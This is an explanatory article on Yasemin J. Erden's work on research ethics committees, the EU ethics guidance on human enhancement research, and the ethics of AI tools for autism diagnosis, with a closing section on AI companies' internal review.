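# Yasemin J. Erden on research ethics committees and the governance of AI research

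## Erden's work and how ethics committees review AI research

Yasemin J. Erden is a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands who works on artificial intelligence, neurotechnology and research ethics. She also chairs one of the university's research ethics committees. A research ethics committee (REC) reviews planned research against ethical standards, usually before the researchers collect any data. In the United States, such a committee is called an institutional review board. These committees developed to review medical experiments, in which a researcher meets a volunteer who can agree or refuse to take part. Much AI research involves no such meeting, and universities have struggled to fit it into the older system.

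Erden appears to have published nothing devoted to how research ethics committees should review AI research. Erden's work addresses the question indirectly, through guidance on human enhancement written with the philosopher Philip Brey for the EU-funded SIENNA project, writing on AI in diagnosis, and an argument about why measures to promote research integrity can fail. Proposals to change the review of AI research have come from other people.

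Before joining Twente, Erden was a senior lecturer in philosophy at St Mary's University, Twickenham. The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society, elected Erden to its committee in January 2014. Erden served as its workshop officer and later as vice chair, according to St Mary's University's *Academic Made RSA Fellow and Appointed Vice Chair of AI Society*, and AISB still lists Erden as vice chair. Erden was also elected to the council of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, a charity that promotes philosophy to academics and the general public, according to the university's *St Mary's Dr Yasemin J Erden elected to Royal Institute of Philosophy*.

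Erden is an associate professor at the University of Twente. According to the 4TU.Ethics profile *Y.J. Erden*, Erden's research covers the philosophy of minds and brains, including psychiatry, and the philosophy of technology. The University of Twente lists two talks from one week of July 2023, one on AI in psychiatry and the other on ethics practice in NanoBubbles, a project on the correction of science.

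Erden's committee role is the most directly relevant to ethics review. The member list on the University of Twente's *Ethics Committee BMS / Domain Humanities & Social Sciences* page gives Erden's roles as chair, member and reviewer, but no starting date. (BMS is the faculty of Behavioural, Management and Social Sciences.) The post is evidence of practical experience with reviewing research, but not of any particular view about AI projects.

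### What a committee reviews

The rules that RECs apply come mostly from medicine, and several followed scandals. Judges at Nuremberg drew up ten principles for permissible experiments in 1947, after the trial of Nazi doctors. The World Medical Association issued its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 followed, among other cases, a 40-year study at Tuskegee in which researchers observed Black men with untreated syphilis and withheld the cure once one existed. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of RECs and AI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that these codes all assume a clear relationship between a researcher and a research subject.

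The Institute also distinguishes three kinds of ethical risk that people tend to conflate. Research can harm its participants, it can lack integrity by being dishonest or unreliable, and its results can later harm society. RECs traditionally deal with harm to participants and leave integrity largely to peer reviewers and whistleblowers, while in most places no one regularly reviews research for harm to society.

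The University of Twente's Executive Board approved the university's *Research Ethics Policy* in October 2019. Four committees review research there: one for the natural and engineering sciences, one for computer and information sciences, one for the humanities and social sciences (Erden's), and one for geo-information sciences. Medical research that falls under the Dutch act on human subjects goes to an accredited medical committee instead.

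Under the policy, a researcher begins with a self-assessment, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question. If every answer is "no", the researcher gets a positive opinion without further review. Otherwise, the file goes to a committee member, who can ask for the study protocol and consult a colleague. The whole committee meets over a proposal when the two assessors disagree, when both are in doubt, or when the methods are so new that there is no precedent. It decides by majority, and the chair breaks ties. Erden's committee now seems to run a stricter version, since its secretary assigns every application to a reviewer, who aims to finish within ten working days.

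Researchers under Erden's committee may not start collecting data until they have a positive opinion, and the committee does no retrospective reviews. Approval normally lasts one year. Researchers must report any substantive change to the methods or design, and the secretary decides, with the original reviewer if necessary, whether it needs a fresh application. The 2019 policy describes the committees' advice as non-binding, which seems a little inconsistent with the faculty's rule that nobody may begin without it. Researchers who disagree can appeal to a university-wide committee made up of the chairs and vice-chairs of all four committees. This committee also handles complex or controversial proposals that cross domains.

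Some AI research from Erden's own faculty goes to the computer science ethics committee, which the BMS page suggests for AI-related and cyber-security projects. According to the University of Twente's *Ethics Committee Computer & Information Science* page, that committee covers any project that designs or develops new information technology, including data sets for AI modules. Erden's committee still reviews research on the role and effects of new technology in people's lives, according to the university's *Scientific Integrity* page. A psychologist who interviews patients about a diagnostic chatbot would presumably apply to Erden's committee, while the engineer who builds the chatbot would apply to the computer science committee.

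Twente's policy is wider than the traditional model in that researchers should care for the legitimate interests of groups and individuals "that might be affected by the results of the research", not only those who take part. All four committees are supposed to ask whether a project could foreseeably lead to products or knowledge that damage people's safety, rights or opportunities, or that increase discrimination. The computer science committee has extra guidelines on surveillance, combining data sources, and whether anyone can retrieve the reasons for an automated decision.

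But not every project that raises issues reviewers should consider has to be submitted for review. Review is mandatory only for research with human subjects or potentially sensitive data. For other research, the policy only recommends that researchers check for ethical issues, and it lists artificial intelligence among the examples. A team could therefore train a model on data that contain nothing personal, with serious consequences for people who never appear in the data, and no university-wide rule would require the team to submit its plan for review. Individual faculties may set stricter rules.

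### Where AI research strains the model

A team might want to train an image classifier on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of 70,000 photographs of faces from a photo-sharing site. The first difficulty is consent, because the researchers mostly have no way of finding the people in the pictures. Whoever first posted a photograph may have accepted a licence that permits copying, but that is not informed consent to a study, in which a person learns the purpose and the risks and can later withdraw.

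Committees treat such data differently. American federal rules exempt several kinds of work with publicly available or existing data, so a project like this one might never come before a review board there. At Twente it probably would, because faces can identify people. The policy then calls for informed consent or, failing that, a "proper justification" for reusing the data, and the reviewer has to decide what counts as proper. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops named consent and privacy among the hardest problems that RECs face with AI, though some worried that committees spend so much effort on consent that they neglect other harms.

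Even valid consent covers less than it used to, because a model can infer things that people never disclosed. Researchers at Facebook built a system to detect suicidal intent in users' posts, and the company could pass its findings to the police for welfare checks. These users had shared no medical records, but the system in effect produced health information from their ordinary writing, and the rules that protect a psychiatrist's notes did not apply to that information.

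Now suppose the team claims its classifier can tell from a face whether someone is gay or a criminal. The Institute cites image-recognition projects of both kinds that passed institutional review. The main danger is to the people the classifier is later used on, and the original 70,000 people may not be harmed. A committee that asks only how researchers treat their subjects could approve such a project while correctly applying its own standards. Twente's broader guidelines would give a reviewer grounds to object, if the reviewer sees the proposal and foresees the use.

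Most RECs assess a project once, at the start, based on what the applicant thinks the risks are. This is a problem because risks are hard to foresee. AI research can move from paper to product very fast. The Institute gives the example of text-to-image software, where commercial services appeared less than a year after the first research releases of 2020 and 2021. Other people can also use a published model or data set for something its makers never considered. Twente's rule on amendments covers researchers who change their method, but it doesn't obviously cover those who keep to the approved method and discover halfway through that the model can do something alarming. Twente expects researchers to monitor ethical developments in their own work, but relies on them to notice such problems.

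Many RECs rely on unpaid volunteers, and one complaint in the Institute's workshops was that the few people with the right expertise risk being overloaded. A reviewer who doesn't know how training data affect a model's errors will have trouble judging an applicant's assurance that the errors are small. Reviewers without that knowledge may fall back on what the forms already cover, such as storage and anonymisation. The Institute found signs that both researchers and committees reduce AI ethics to data protection in this way.

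Twente partly addresses this. Under its policy, committee members get working hours for the task and must have scientific or technical expertise in their committee's domain, and AI projects go to computer scientists. Twente prefers, but does not require, that a committee include one member with ethical or legal training. Splitting the work by discipline therefore risks leaving review to people who understand the system but are not the best trained to think about its effects.

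### Proposals for reform, and the case against a wider remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study in December 2022, together with six invented research proposals for training reviewers, which it had developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The study drew on literature, eight expert interviews, and workshops held in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It is good evidence of what people close to the problem worried about, but weaker evidence of how common each failure was, and the Institute did not test its remedies. The workshops took place before ChatGPT was released, though the study's criticisms concern the design of committees more than any particular technology.

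Its most important proposal is to review high-risk projects more than once, for instance when the researchers collect data and again when they are ready to publish. This is a form of post-approval monitoring, in which ethical checks continue after a committee approves a project. The Alan Turing Institute already reviewed its projects at several stages. For the face classifier, a check before publication would come too late to help the people in the photographs, but it could still help everyone else, because by then the team knows what the model does and can restrict access or decide not to release it.

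The Institute also wanted researchers to write statements about the broader effects of their work on society, and committees to include people from several disciplines and people whom the research might affect. It recommended that national bodies draw up common principles, a sort of "Belmont 2.0", because a 2011 survey had found that American boards reached sharply different decisions on similar projects. It asked institutions and funders to pay for these measures.

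A second review of every project would be hard to fund and would come close to doubling reviewers' workload. When Erden's committee was looking for a new chair, it was handling about 1,100 requests a year with seven members and ten additional reviewers, according to the University of Twente's *The BMS/domain HSS ethics committee is looking for a new chair*. Shared evenly, that is about 65 requests each, on top of teaching and research. Tired reviewers who have to assess the future of society as well as the wording of a consent form may well do both worse, leaving participants, the people RECs exist to protect, less well protected.

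Committees may also lack the competence for a wider remit, even with more staff. The Institute concedes that bias and misuse are hard for a single committee to predict, and that few frameworks exist for weighing the benefits of research to society. If boards already disagree about harm to participants in similar studies, they will probably disagree more about what strangers might do with a result in five years' time. A wider remit would also let a few appointed academics discourage a line of inquiry because of where it might lead, which is a larger power than insisting on a proper consent form. Researchers often already see RECs as compliance offices, and could easily end up copying a compulsory impact statement from their last application.

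These objections count against making every committee responsible for every consequence. They are weaker against the Institute's proposal to reserve repeat review for high-risk work. Twente's procedure already sorts proposals by risk and sends the difficult ones upwards, so a first reviewer could mark the occasional project for a second review without re-reviewing the other thousand. Academic freedom is also less of a worry where a committee's advice is non-binding and open to appeal, though such a committee has less power to stop a project.

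University committees review only part of the field, which is a harder limit to overcome. Companies do much of the AI research, American rules exempt privately funded work, and many corporate RECs keep their procedures and decisions confidential. The Institute asked companies to be more open, but a university cannot make them comply by tightening its own review.

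## The European guidance on research that could enhance people

Funders can impose conditions that a university committee cannot, because they can refuse to pay. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme, reviews the ethics of proposals itself, and its guidance for that review includes a document by Erden and Brey on human enhancement. This covers interventions meant to improve people beyond what is typical or normal, such as an artificial leg that outperforms a biological one or a drug that sharpens a healthy person's concentration.

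The guidance is Erden's most direct contribution to ethics review. Only a small part of it concerns AI, but it addresses a problem that reviewers also face with AI research, which is that a project can treat its participants well and still produce something that mainly affects other people, years later, in a setting the applicants never described. Philosophers had long argued about enhancement, but Erden and Brey wrote in a 2022 *Science* article, *Ethics guidelines for human enhancement R&D*, that there was no systematic means of overseeing research that could lead to it. Their guidelines were meant to fill that gap, and the European Commission endorsed them in 2021.

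### From a survey to a general text

SIENNA studied three areas of technology: human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. Partners in 12 countries first searched for existing professional codes, advice from national ethics bodies, and instructions on writing research ethics protocols. Tambornino, Lanzerath and colleagues (2019) report in *Survey of REC approaches and codes for human enhancement* that the partners found codes on particular practices, most often the non-medical use of drugs, but no code on enhancement in general and no enhancement guidance written for RECs. One likely reason is that no single profession works on enhancement. Genomics and AI have their own professional bodies, whereas neurologists, pharmacists, surgeons and engineers might all end up enhancing someone.

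The team also sent a questionnaire to 30 members of the European Network of Research Ethics Committees in August 2018, and 13 replied. None was more than slightly aware of enhancement technologies, or of AI and robotics. Asked whether their committee offered researchers any special guidance, 93% said no for enhancement and 86% said no for AI and robotics. Neither percentage is possible with 13 respondents, so the count is slightly off somewhere. The sample is too small to show much about Europe's committees as a whole, but the answers fit what the 12 searches found.

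Some respondents did not want more guidance. One wrote that most abuses happen because researchers disregard existing norms, and that the best guidance on human enhancement would explain why the concept should be banned. Another thought the general principles of research ethics were enough. Others asked for a guide to the concerns such projects raise, and nearly all wanted training.

Kühler, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Proposal for an ethical framework for human enhancement*, then considered whether SIENNA should write guidelines at all. Brey was one of the lead contributors; Erden was not involved. There were decent reasons not to write them. Hardly anyone was running a research programme on enhancement, a SIENNA survey of 11,000 people had found them split on many of the moral questions, and the term covers everything from eyebrow lifts to inheritable genetic changes. The main reason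 for going ahead seems to have been that enhancements would probably begin as medical treatments. Once a company has developed a treatment, paid for trials in patients and shown that it is safe, an enhancing use needs little further money or testing. Reviewers who wait for a project that is labelled as enhancement research may therefore see it only after most of the work has been done.

That left the choice between one general set of guidelines and a separate set for each field. General guidelines are consistent but can be too vague to settle a case. Field-specific ones are precise, but the people who write them may not know of each other's work, and a device that belongs to two fields could fall under conflicting rules. Kühler and colleagues recommended combining the two, with general guidelines as a shared basis and specific ones where a field needs them. They left RECs a lot of freedom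 in applying either kind. A committee could reject all enhancement research, allow it under conditions, or use the questions only to make researchers think.

### How an applicant and a reviewer use the guidance

The general guidance, *Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021), came out in May 2021 and is addressed to researchers in every discipline. A Commission official reviewed it, but the views in it are the authors' own.

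An applicant begins with two questions, and a "yes" to either brings the project under the guidance. The first is whether the research aims, even partly, to develop, test or enable interventions "in or on the body" that raise physical or mental capabilities "beyond typical, average, or 'normal' levels". A drug to help healthy people concentrate would qualify. The second is whether the project is developing something that could serve the same purpose "without significant additional R&D". A cochlear implant would qualify if, on the right settings, it also let its user hear sounds outside the human range.

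The second question is the one that applies to medical researchers who would never describe their work as enhancement. It is still narrower than what Kühler and colleagues had suggested, which was that committees also ask whether a project was likely to lead to further innovations that someone could use for enhancement. Many researchers in basic neuroscience would have to answer "yes" to that, so leaving it out was probably sensible, but the guidance now does not cover research whose uses are two or three steps away.

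Erden and Brey name AI once, in a list of fields that could produce enhancements, along with augmented reality and human-machine interaction. Several other provisions concern computing: researchers should consider who will own software that becomes "indivisible from the user", treat technology that needs updates as higher-risk, and tell recipients what data a device collects.

An AI system that people merely use probably falls outside the guidance. Erden and Brey treat night-vision goggles and coffee as familiar aids, different from controversial enhancements, and a chatbot that helps someone write is much more like the goggles than like an implant. But the second test question leaves out the phrase about the body, so a reviewer who reads it literally could apply it to a coding assistant that lets an average programmer outperform a typical one. The definition at the start of the document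 does mention the body, which suggests that Erden and Brey did not intend this. A brain implant that uses AI to decide when to stimulate would fall under the guidance on either reading.

After a "yes", the applicant follows four steps:

1. In the proposal, name enhancement as an ethical issue, make a preliminary assessment, and say which part of the project will deal with it. If something in the plan is impermissible, change the plan.
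2. When the project starts, carry out a fuller assessment and write a mitigation strategy. Erden and Brey suggest that a trained ethicist do this together with the researchers.
3. During the project, update both documents and check whether the mitigation works.
4. Keep a record of all of it.

Step three is a form of post-approval monitoring, which most RECs lack. Unlike in the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for repeat review, the research consortium monitors itself. A reviewer sees the monitoring plan, but whether anyone outside the project later looks at the results depends on the funder.

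The fuller assessment covers five groups of issues, starting with whether the research is permissible at all. Genetic enhancement is illegal under the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine that binds only the countries that have ratified it. Erden and Brey also rule out enhancement research that damages healthy tissue without medical necessity, and they say that trials with significant risk and no clear medical benefit are likely to be unethical. A project that cannot avoid these practices "cannot proceed and will not be eligible for funding".

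On autonomy, the applicant has to show that no foreseeable use would impair independent thought, narrow a person's emotions to suit an employer or an army, or distort their personality. The University of Twente gave amphetamine as an example. For someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the benefits may outweigh mood swings and anxiety that affect their decisions, but a healthy person who takes it to stay alert runs similar risks and has less to gain.

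The health requirements are stricter than an ordinary safety check. An enhancement, especially an irreversible one, should bring a clear benefit over the recipient's whole life, and the assessment should include effects such as addiction, stigma and loss of identity. Researchers should also say whether a reversible alternative would achieve the same result.

On fairness, Erden and Brey call for a social and ethical impact assessment before and during the research, and for the involvement of stakeholders, including people whom the technology would affect only indirectly. They also say the work should proceed only if there is "enough support from stakeholders". This could be the most demanding requirement in the document or mean very little, because they set no threshold and do not say whose objection would count. SIENNA's own survey had found the public divided.

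The last group covers consent and privacy. Erden and Brey advise that people who cannot consent, such as young children, should receive an enhancement only after it has shown clear benefits and minimal risks in consenting adults and has become widely accepted among them. Applicants should take "extreme caution" over uses in workplaces, schools and armed forces, where people may be unable to refuse. Erden and Brey advise against developing any enhancement for those settings that is irreversible or sits inside the body.

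The enhancement guidance refers researchers to another SIENNA report, *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, for a step-by-step method of assessing new technologies in general. Researchers can use that report, by Brey, Erden and eight colleagues, for issues that the enhancement guidance does not cover.

### A memory implant as a test case

Erden and Brey returned to the guidelines in a 2023 paper, *Neurotechnology and ethics guidelines for human enhancement*. Their case study is the hippocampal cognitive prosthesis, an implant meant to improve memory. The hippocampus is the part of the brain that forms new long-term memories. According to USC ITEMS's *Hippocampal Prosthesis*, the implant bypasses damaged tissue by re-creating the pattern of signals that healthy neurons would produce. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake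 Forest University announced that they had used such a device to help people recall specific memories, by stimulating the brain during visual recognition tasks.

Suppose a consortium asks Horizon Europe to fund a similar implant for people with Alzheimer's disease. The applicants could answer "no" to the first test question, since they want to bring patients back towards normal memory. The second question is harder because a device that substitutes for damaged neurons might do nothing for a brain whose neurons already work, and nobody can settle that from the proposal. But the developers themselves describe "restoring or enhancing memory functions", and Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Neural Prosthetic Device Can Help Humans Restore Memory* (2024) presents the work as a promising avenue for cognitive enhancement. A reviewer who had read both pages would have good reason to insist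 on a "yes" to the second question.

Permissibility then limits who can take part. A trial in patients can go ahead under the usual medical rules, because the patients stand to benefit. Putting electrodes into healthy volunteers to see whether their memory improves would expose them to the risks of brain surgery for no medical reason, so the consortium would have to drop that part.

Autonomy is less straightforward, because memories are part of what makes someone the same person over time. The guidance warns against changes that disrupt a person's sense of a continuous self, or their ability to act in line with their own beliefs, desires and memories. In *Memory, identity, and technology*, van der Weij and Erden (2025) argue that the device's developers assume functionalism about the mind, which roughly means that a memory process is defined by what it does, so electronics that do the same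 job can stand in for neurons. If that is wrong, or only partly right, a patient could score better on a recall test while their relation to their own past changes in ways the test doesn't measure. A reviewer can ask the consortium to interview patients about such changes as well as test their recall, without first deciding whether functionalism is right.

Many people with advanced Alzheimer's disease cannot consent to a trial of the implant. If the implant counts as an enhancement for them, the guidance says to wait until it has become widely accepted among adults who can consent, which could take decades. If it counts as therapy, ordinary medical rules for such patients apply. Erden and Brey acknowledge that the relation between enhancement and medicine is unclear. The sensible reading is that the stricter rule applies only to improvement beyond typical memory.

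The reviewer would also ask who else wants the device. IEEE Pulse reported that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on memory implants because so many service members had memory problems after brain injuries. Treating those injuries is therapy, but using the same implant to improve the recall of uninjured soldiers would be an internal enhancement for military use, which the guidance advises against developing.

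### From the clinic to the factory and the army

One of the guidance's examples is powered exoskeletons, which are wearable machines that move or strengthen the wearer's limbs. An exoskeleton for people with physical impairments comes under the second test question if healthy people could use it with minimal changes. In *An ethical assessment of powered exoskeletons*, Erden and Rainey (2024) examine the technology in three settings. The ethical questions differ considerably between settings, even though the machine may be almost the same.

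When exoskeletons are used in a clinic, the main questions are about access and what counts as a good life with a disability. Current models cost around 80,000 euros, and some still require crutches. They can matter enormously to a paralysed person who wants to walk. But if money and attention go to helping a few people stand, ramps and lifts for other wheelchair users may become a lower priority.

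In a factory, the person who wears an exoskeleton may not be the one who benefits from it. Because exoskeletons could prevent injuries, an employer might make them compulsory. Manual workers are often badly paid and easy to replace, so they have little power to object. A manager may decide that someone who lifts with less effort can work a longer shift. Designers also tend to build for an average male body, which could shut women out of jobs that come to depend on exoskeletons.

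Some exoskeleton controllers can learn a repetitive task from the wearer and then carry it out without human effort. Workers who wear one could therefore train their own replacement. This risk is the closest the paper comes to the ethics of AI, and an ordinary consent form for testing the device would be unlikely to mention it.

Exoskeletons that respond to nerve signals also create a privacy problem, since those signals may reveal more about the wearer's nervous system than is needed to control the movement. Erden and Rainey think such data would probably not count as personal data under European data protection law. That seems doubtful, since the law covers information about any identifiable person, and an employer would normally know who was wearing which machine. But they are right that the data deserve protection either way.

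Soldiers have even less freedom than factory workers to refuse an exoskeleton. They may carry 60 or 70 kilograms on deployment, so the device has a clear appeal. Erden and Rainey worry that commanders could come to see the soldier as part of the machine, and that better-equipped armies might attempt operations they would once have ruled out. Some exoskeletons can walk for their users, so an enemy who hacked the software might control the wearer's movements.

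The guidance is weaker for exoskeletons than for implants. Because workers can take an exoskeleton off after a shift, the advice against internal or irreversible enhancements doesn't apply, and the applicant only has to assess and reduce the risk of coercion. But a worker who will lose their job for refusing the device is under the same pressure whether or not it is removable.

### Foresight, and research outside EU funding

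Erden and Rainey say funders are responsible for assessing early whether others could adapt a project for military or other unintended purposes, even if the answers are tentative. They concede that such uses may be hard for funders to predict. Erden and Brey make the same concession in SIENNA's policy brief *Promoting ethics for human enhancement technologies* (2021), particularly for cases where nobody is looking for enhancement potential.

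The memory implant and the exoskeleton are fairly easy cases, because people already discuss their enhancing uses in public. A harder case is a team that honestly answers "no" to both questions and then discovers an enhancing use in its second year. The four steps begin only after a "yes", so this team has no monitoring plan to update. Applicants also have a reason to answer "no", since "yes" means more work. Asking the two questions again at each progress report would take little effort and catch some of these projects.

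In their policy brief, Erden and Brey propose a European expert body to follow developments in enhancement, assess their consequences and advise policymakers. They also call for a comprehensive review of how funders and RECs decide on enhancement research, and a decision on whether enhancement belongs to medicine. An expert body could tell reviewers what a new kind of implant might plausibly do, which few committee members would know. It would not remove the uncertainty, and it would have no obvious authority over private companies.

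The guidance does not bind projects that take no EU money. National law and medical regulations still apply to them, and a university REC can choose to adopt the two questions. But Kühler and colleagues expected some enhancement research to take place in countries with lax trial rules, in private companies and in defence programmes, and the memory implant is American. A review of memory prosthetics, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, notes that American and European regulators have routes for approving therapeutic devices but lack frameworks for enhancement.

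There is little public evidence of the guidance in use. The same review credits Erden and Brey with six ethical principles for cognitive enhancement, which shows that people in the field know their work, but not that ethics panels apply it. In the United States, Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function*, still reported a lack of ethical guidelines for enhancing healthy people, three years after the Commission endorsed the guidance. No published account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a Horizon Europe panel changing or rejecting a project because of the guidance. Panels may well have done so in confidence, but until the Commission publishes such cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the two questions identify the projects they should.

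## AI in diagnosis and the claims of AI companies

A tool that helps a clinician diagnose autism doesn't enhance anyone, so the guidance on human enhancement would not cover it. Erden's main work on such tools is *Automating autism assessment* (2021), written with Hummerstone and Rainey. The paper is mostly about whether AI would improve the diagnosis of adults. It leaves aside the broader ethical implications and does not discuss research ethics committees, so any guidance for committees has to be inferred from it.

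### What automation might fix in autism diagnosis

Adults in England who sought an autism diagnosis between April 2019 and January 2020 waited 361 days on average from first contact to diagnosis. People aged 45 to 64 waited about 480 days. The assessment often relies on the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised, in which a clinician spends one to two hours asking 93 questions about the person's development since childhood. The clinician rates each answer to produce scores for social interaction, communication and language, and restricted and repetitive behaviour. Someone who reaches the cut-off in all three areas gets the diagnosis.

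Erden and colleagues object that the existing criteria for diagnosing autism count only deficits, although close attention to detail can be disabling in one setting and useful in another, such as proofreading. They also object that the result depends on how a clinician, who may well not be autistic, interprets the person's answers and manner. Many autistic adults have learned to mask by making eye contact, copying other people's gestures and following social scripts. A clinician who misses the masking may rule out autism because the person seems typical.

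By 2020, researchers had proposed several uses of AI in diagnosing autism. Some trained software on past questionnaire results, and others looked for signs of autism in brain scans. Robot playmates could track a child's gaze and movement and adjust their behaviour in response. Erden and colleagues accept that such systems might shorten waiting times and avoid some clinicians' biases about gender and culture. Developers could also update a system with new research faster than a doctor can read it. If they designed it to account for masking, it might find people whom clinicians overlook.

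A system that learns from past diagnoses will repeat any bias of the clinicians who made them and make it look objective. The definition of autism has also changed. The American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* merged several older diagnoses, including Asperger syndrome, into one, and some people who received a diagnosis as children in the 1980s would not get the same one today. Old data may also come from a time when clinicians saw autism as a defect, while many people now see it as a difference.

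In one review that the paper cites, most data sets had only two labels, autism and no autism, which suits algorithms better than it suits people. Software that scores how well someone performs a task can also miss how the task affects them. For example, sustained concentration looks like success but can become a distressing fixation. The robot playmate blurs the line between diagnosis and treatment, because if it classifies a child as autistic and immediately changes its behaviour, treatment has started before a clinician has made any decision.

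Erden and colleagues also doubt that AI would relieve the shortage of specialists, since most proposed tools supplement a clinician's assessment. This seems too pessimistic, because a tool that lets a family doctor diagnose the easy cases would free specialists for the harder ones.

The argument about past diagnoses is the most convincing, since it applies however capable the software is. The claim that AI cannot handle context or conversation is dated, because current chatbots can ask follow-up questions at length, which a 2020 classifier couldn't do. *Comparison of Human Experts and AI in Predicting Autism from Facial Behavior* (2023) argues nearly the opposite of Erden's case. It reasons that because clinicians already diagnose autism from observable behaviour, software that measures behaviour precisely should complement their work well. That is reasonable for behaviour a camera can record,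 but it doesn't help much with an adult who has spent decades learning to hide such behaviour.

In the lecture slides *AI in Medicine and Psychiatry*, Erden applies similar concerns to psychiatry in general. Erden accepts that AI could improve accuracy, consistency and efficiency, but warns against letting it displace the relationship between patient and clinician, especially where an overstretched service wants a technical fix. Erden also wants outsiders to be able to criticise a system's methods and training data, and developers to be able to change a system when a theory behind it fails or a journal retracts a paper. Brain data, in Erden's view, need particular scrutiny because clinicians could use them to bypass what patients say about themselves.

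### Autism tools in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared at least two devices of this kind, both for children. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA data, the FDA first authorised Canvas Dx, a machine-learning tool for children from 18 months to six years old, in 2021 and cleared it again in April 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for EarliPoint, which tracks where a child looks, gives a clearance date of March 2026. Both devices support a clinician's diagnosis but do not replace it.

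Canvas Dx partly answers the objection about two labels, because it can return an indeterminate result. Harvard Health's *FDA approves new autism diagnostic aid* (2021) reported that just under a third of the children in the device's first study got a definite result. The device's published sensitivity, the share of autistic children it identified, is 98.4%. Its specificity, the share of other children for whom it correctly ruled out autism, is 78.9%. These percentages fit a group of 135 children, 64 of them autistic, and so appear to leave out everyone with an indeterminate result. Many of those left out had developmental delays that were harder to tell apart. An indeterminate result is safer than a guess, but specialists must still diagnose most of the children.

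Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) describes another tool, which addresses the problem of overlapping conditions by identifying autism in children who also have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A team at the University of Pennsylvania uses video to measure how well children imitate movements. The team told 6abc, in *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026), that they want to give clinics, schools and families a faster tool, not to replace physicians. But schools and families have no clinician on hand to interpret the result.

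Home videos are harder to analyse. Rasool and Washington (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, tested a system on 100 videos, half of them of autistic people. The AI alone scored 0.54 on a measure of how often it ranks a random autistic person above a random non-autistic one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score rose to 0.76 when human annotators replaced the AI's low-confidence facial readings, but at the strictest setting people had to label about 60% of the frames. Rasool and Washington call the study exploratory and do not claim it establishes clinical validity.

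### An illustration: a classifier trained on stored videos

Suppose a university team obtains 800 videos of children whom a hospital assessed for autism between 2008 and 2018. Each video comes with the hospital's diagnosis. The team wants to train a classifier that labels new videos "autism" or "no autism".

A reviewer who considered only consent and data protection would ask whether the parents agreed to research or only to the assessment, and whether the team should also ask the children who are now adults. Blurring the faces would hide identities but also remove the expressions that the classifier needs, so the reviewer would ask where the team will keep the videos, who can open them and when the team will delete them. The reviewer would also ask whether a family can withdraw after the team has trained the model, and would approve the project if the answers were good.

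Erden's arguments would also lead the reviewer to ask about the diagnoses. The American diagnostic manual changed in 2013, halfway through the data collection, so if the hospital followed it, the early and late labels may not mean the same thing. The hospital's clinicians may also have missed autism in some girls, whose videos would then be labelled "no autism". The classifier would learn to miss similar girls, and the team's accuracy test would count each repeated mistake as a correct answer. To catch this, the team could ask new clinicians to reassess a sample of the children without seeing the original diagnoses.

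Masking matters less here than in adult diagnosis. Erden and colleagues think a child is unlikely to have developed sophisticated masking. The problem probably grows with age, so a reviewer could ask the team to set an upper age limit. The reviewer could also ask for a third label, "uncertain", and for a conversation with the family before anyone acts on a result.

The intended users matter a great deal, because the share of flagged children who are autistic depends on how common autism is among the children tested. A school system might run a classifier as accurate as the definite answers from Canvas Dx on 10,000 pupils. At the worldwide rate given in the scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis*, about 119 of them would be autistic. The classifier would flag 117 of those children and roughly 2,090 who are not autistic, so about one flagged child in 19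 would have the condition. In the Canvas Dx study, about eight in ten flagged children were autistic, because nearly half of the children with definite results were autistic. The reviewer could not learn about this difference from the consent forms for the 800 videos.

Erden and colleagues want developers to examine such problems early in planning and design. An REC might see these as questions of scientific quality, which it normally leaves to peer reviewers, but peer review usually comes after the team has chosen its labels and trained the model. Although nobody can settle what autism is, the committee need not refuse the project for that reason. It could require the team to report errors separately by sex, ethnicity and year of diagnosis, and to state who should not use the classifier. These conditions are fairly easy to meet, whereas reassessing a large sample would not be.

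The two kinds of review will sometimes conflict. Human annotators were associated with better results in Rasool and Washington's study, but if this team hired annotators, more strangers would see the children's faces. A reviewer concerned only with privacy would resist hiring them, while one concerned only with misdiagnosis might insist on it.

### Erden on technology companies

The committee in this example can at least ask the team for its data and methods, which people who want to judge a commercial model often cannot do. Erden raised the problem in an April 2023 interview for *What the Tech Sector Can Learn From TikTok*, an article on the website of the IT company Tanium. Erden said that companies set up expectations of what a technology will be and do, and that this affects how far people trust it.

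GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the month before, was the main example. Erden was reluctant to discuss its specifics because OpenAI had disclosed too little about how it worked, and asked, "So then how can we really assess the claims that are made about it?" This doubt is a little too strong, because outsiders can test what a model does without knowing how it does it, much as doctors tested drugs long before anyone knew how they worked. But outsiders do need to know something about the training data, because a model trained on the test questions may score well without having the skill being tested.

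Erden named Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as a good example because it was clear about its aims, its limitations and what it was changing. This openness does not guarantee that a company's products are good. Erden did not propose a general seal of approval for companies, saying that people can only assess "individual practices, individual technologies, and individual steps" and that "There's no end to that."

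### Internal review and independent committees

AI companies now say much more about how they review their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would struggle to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

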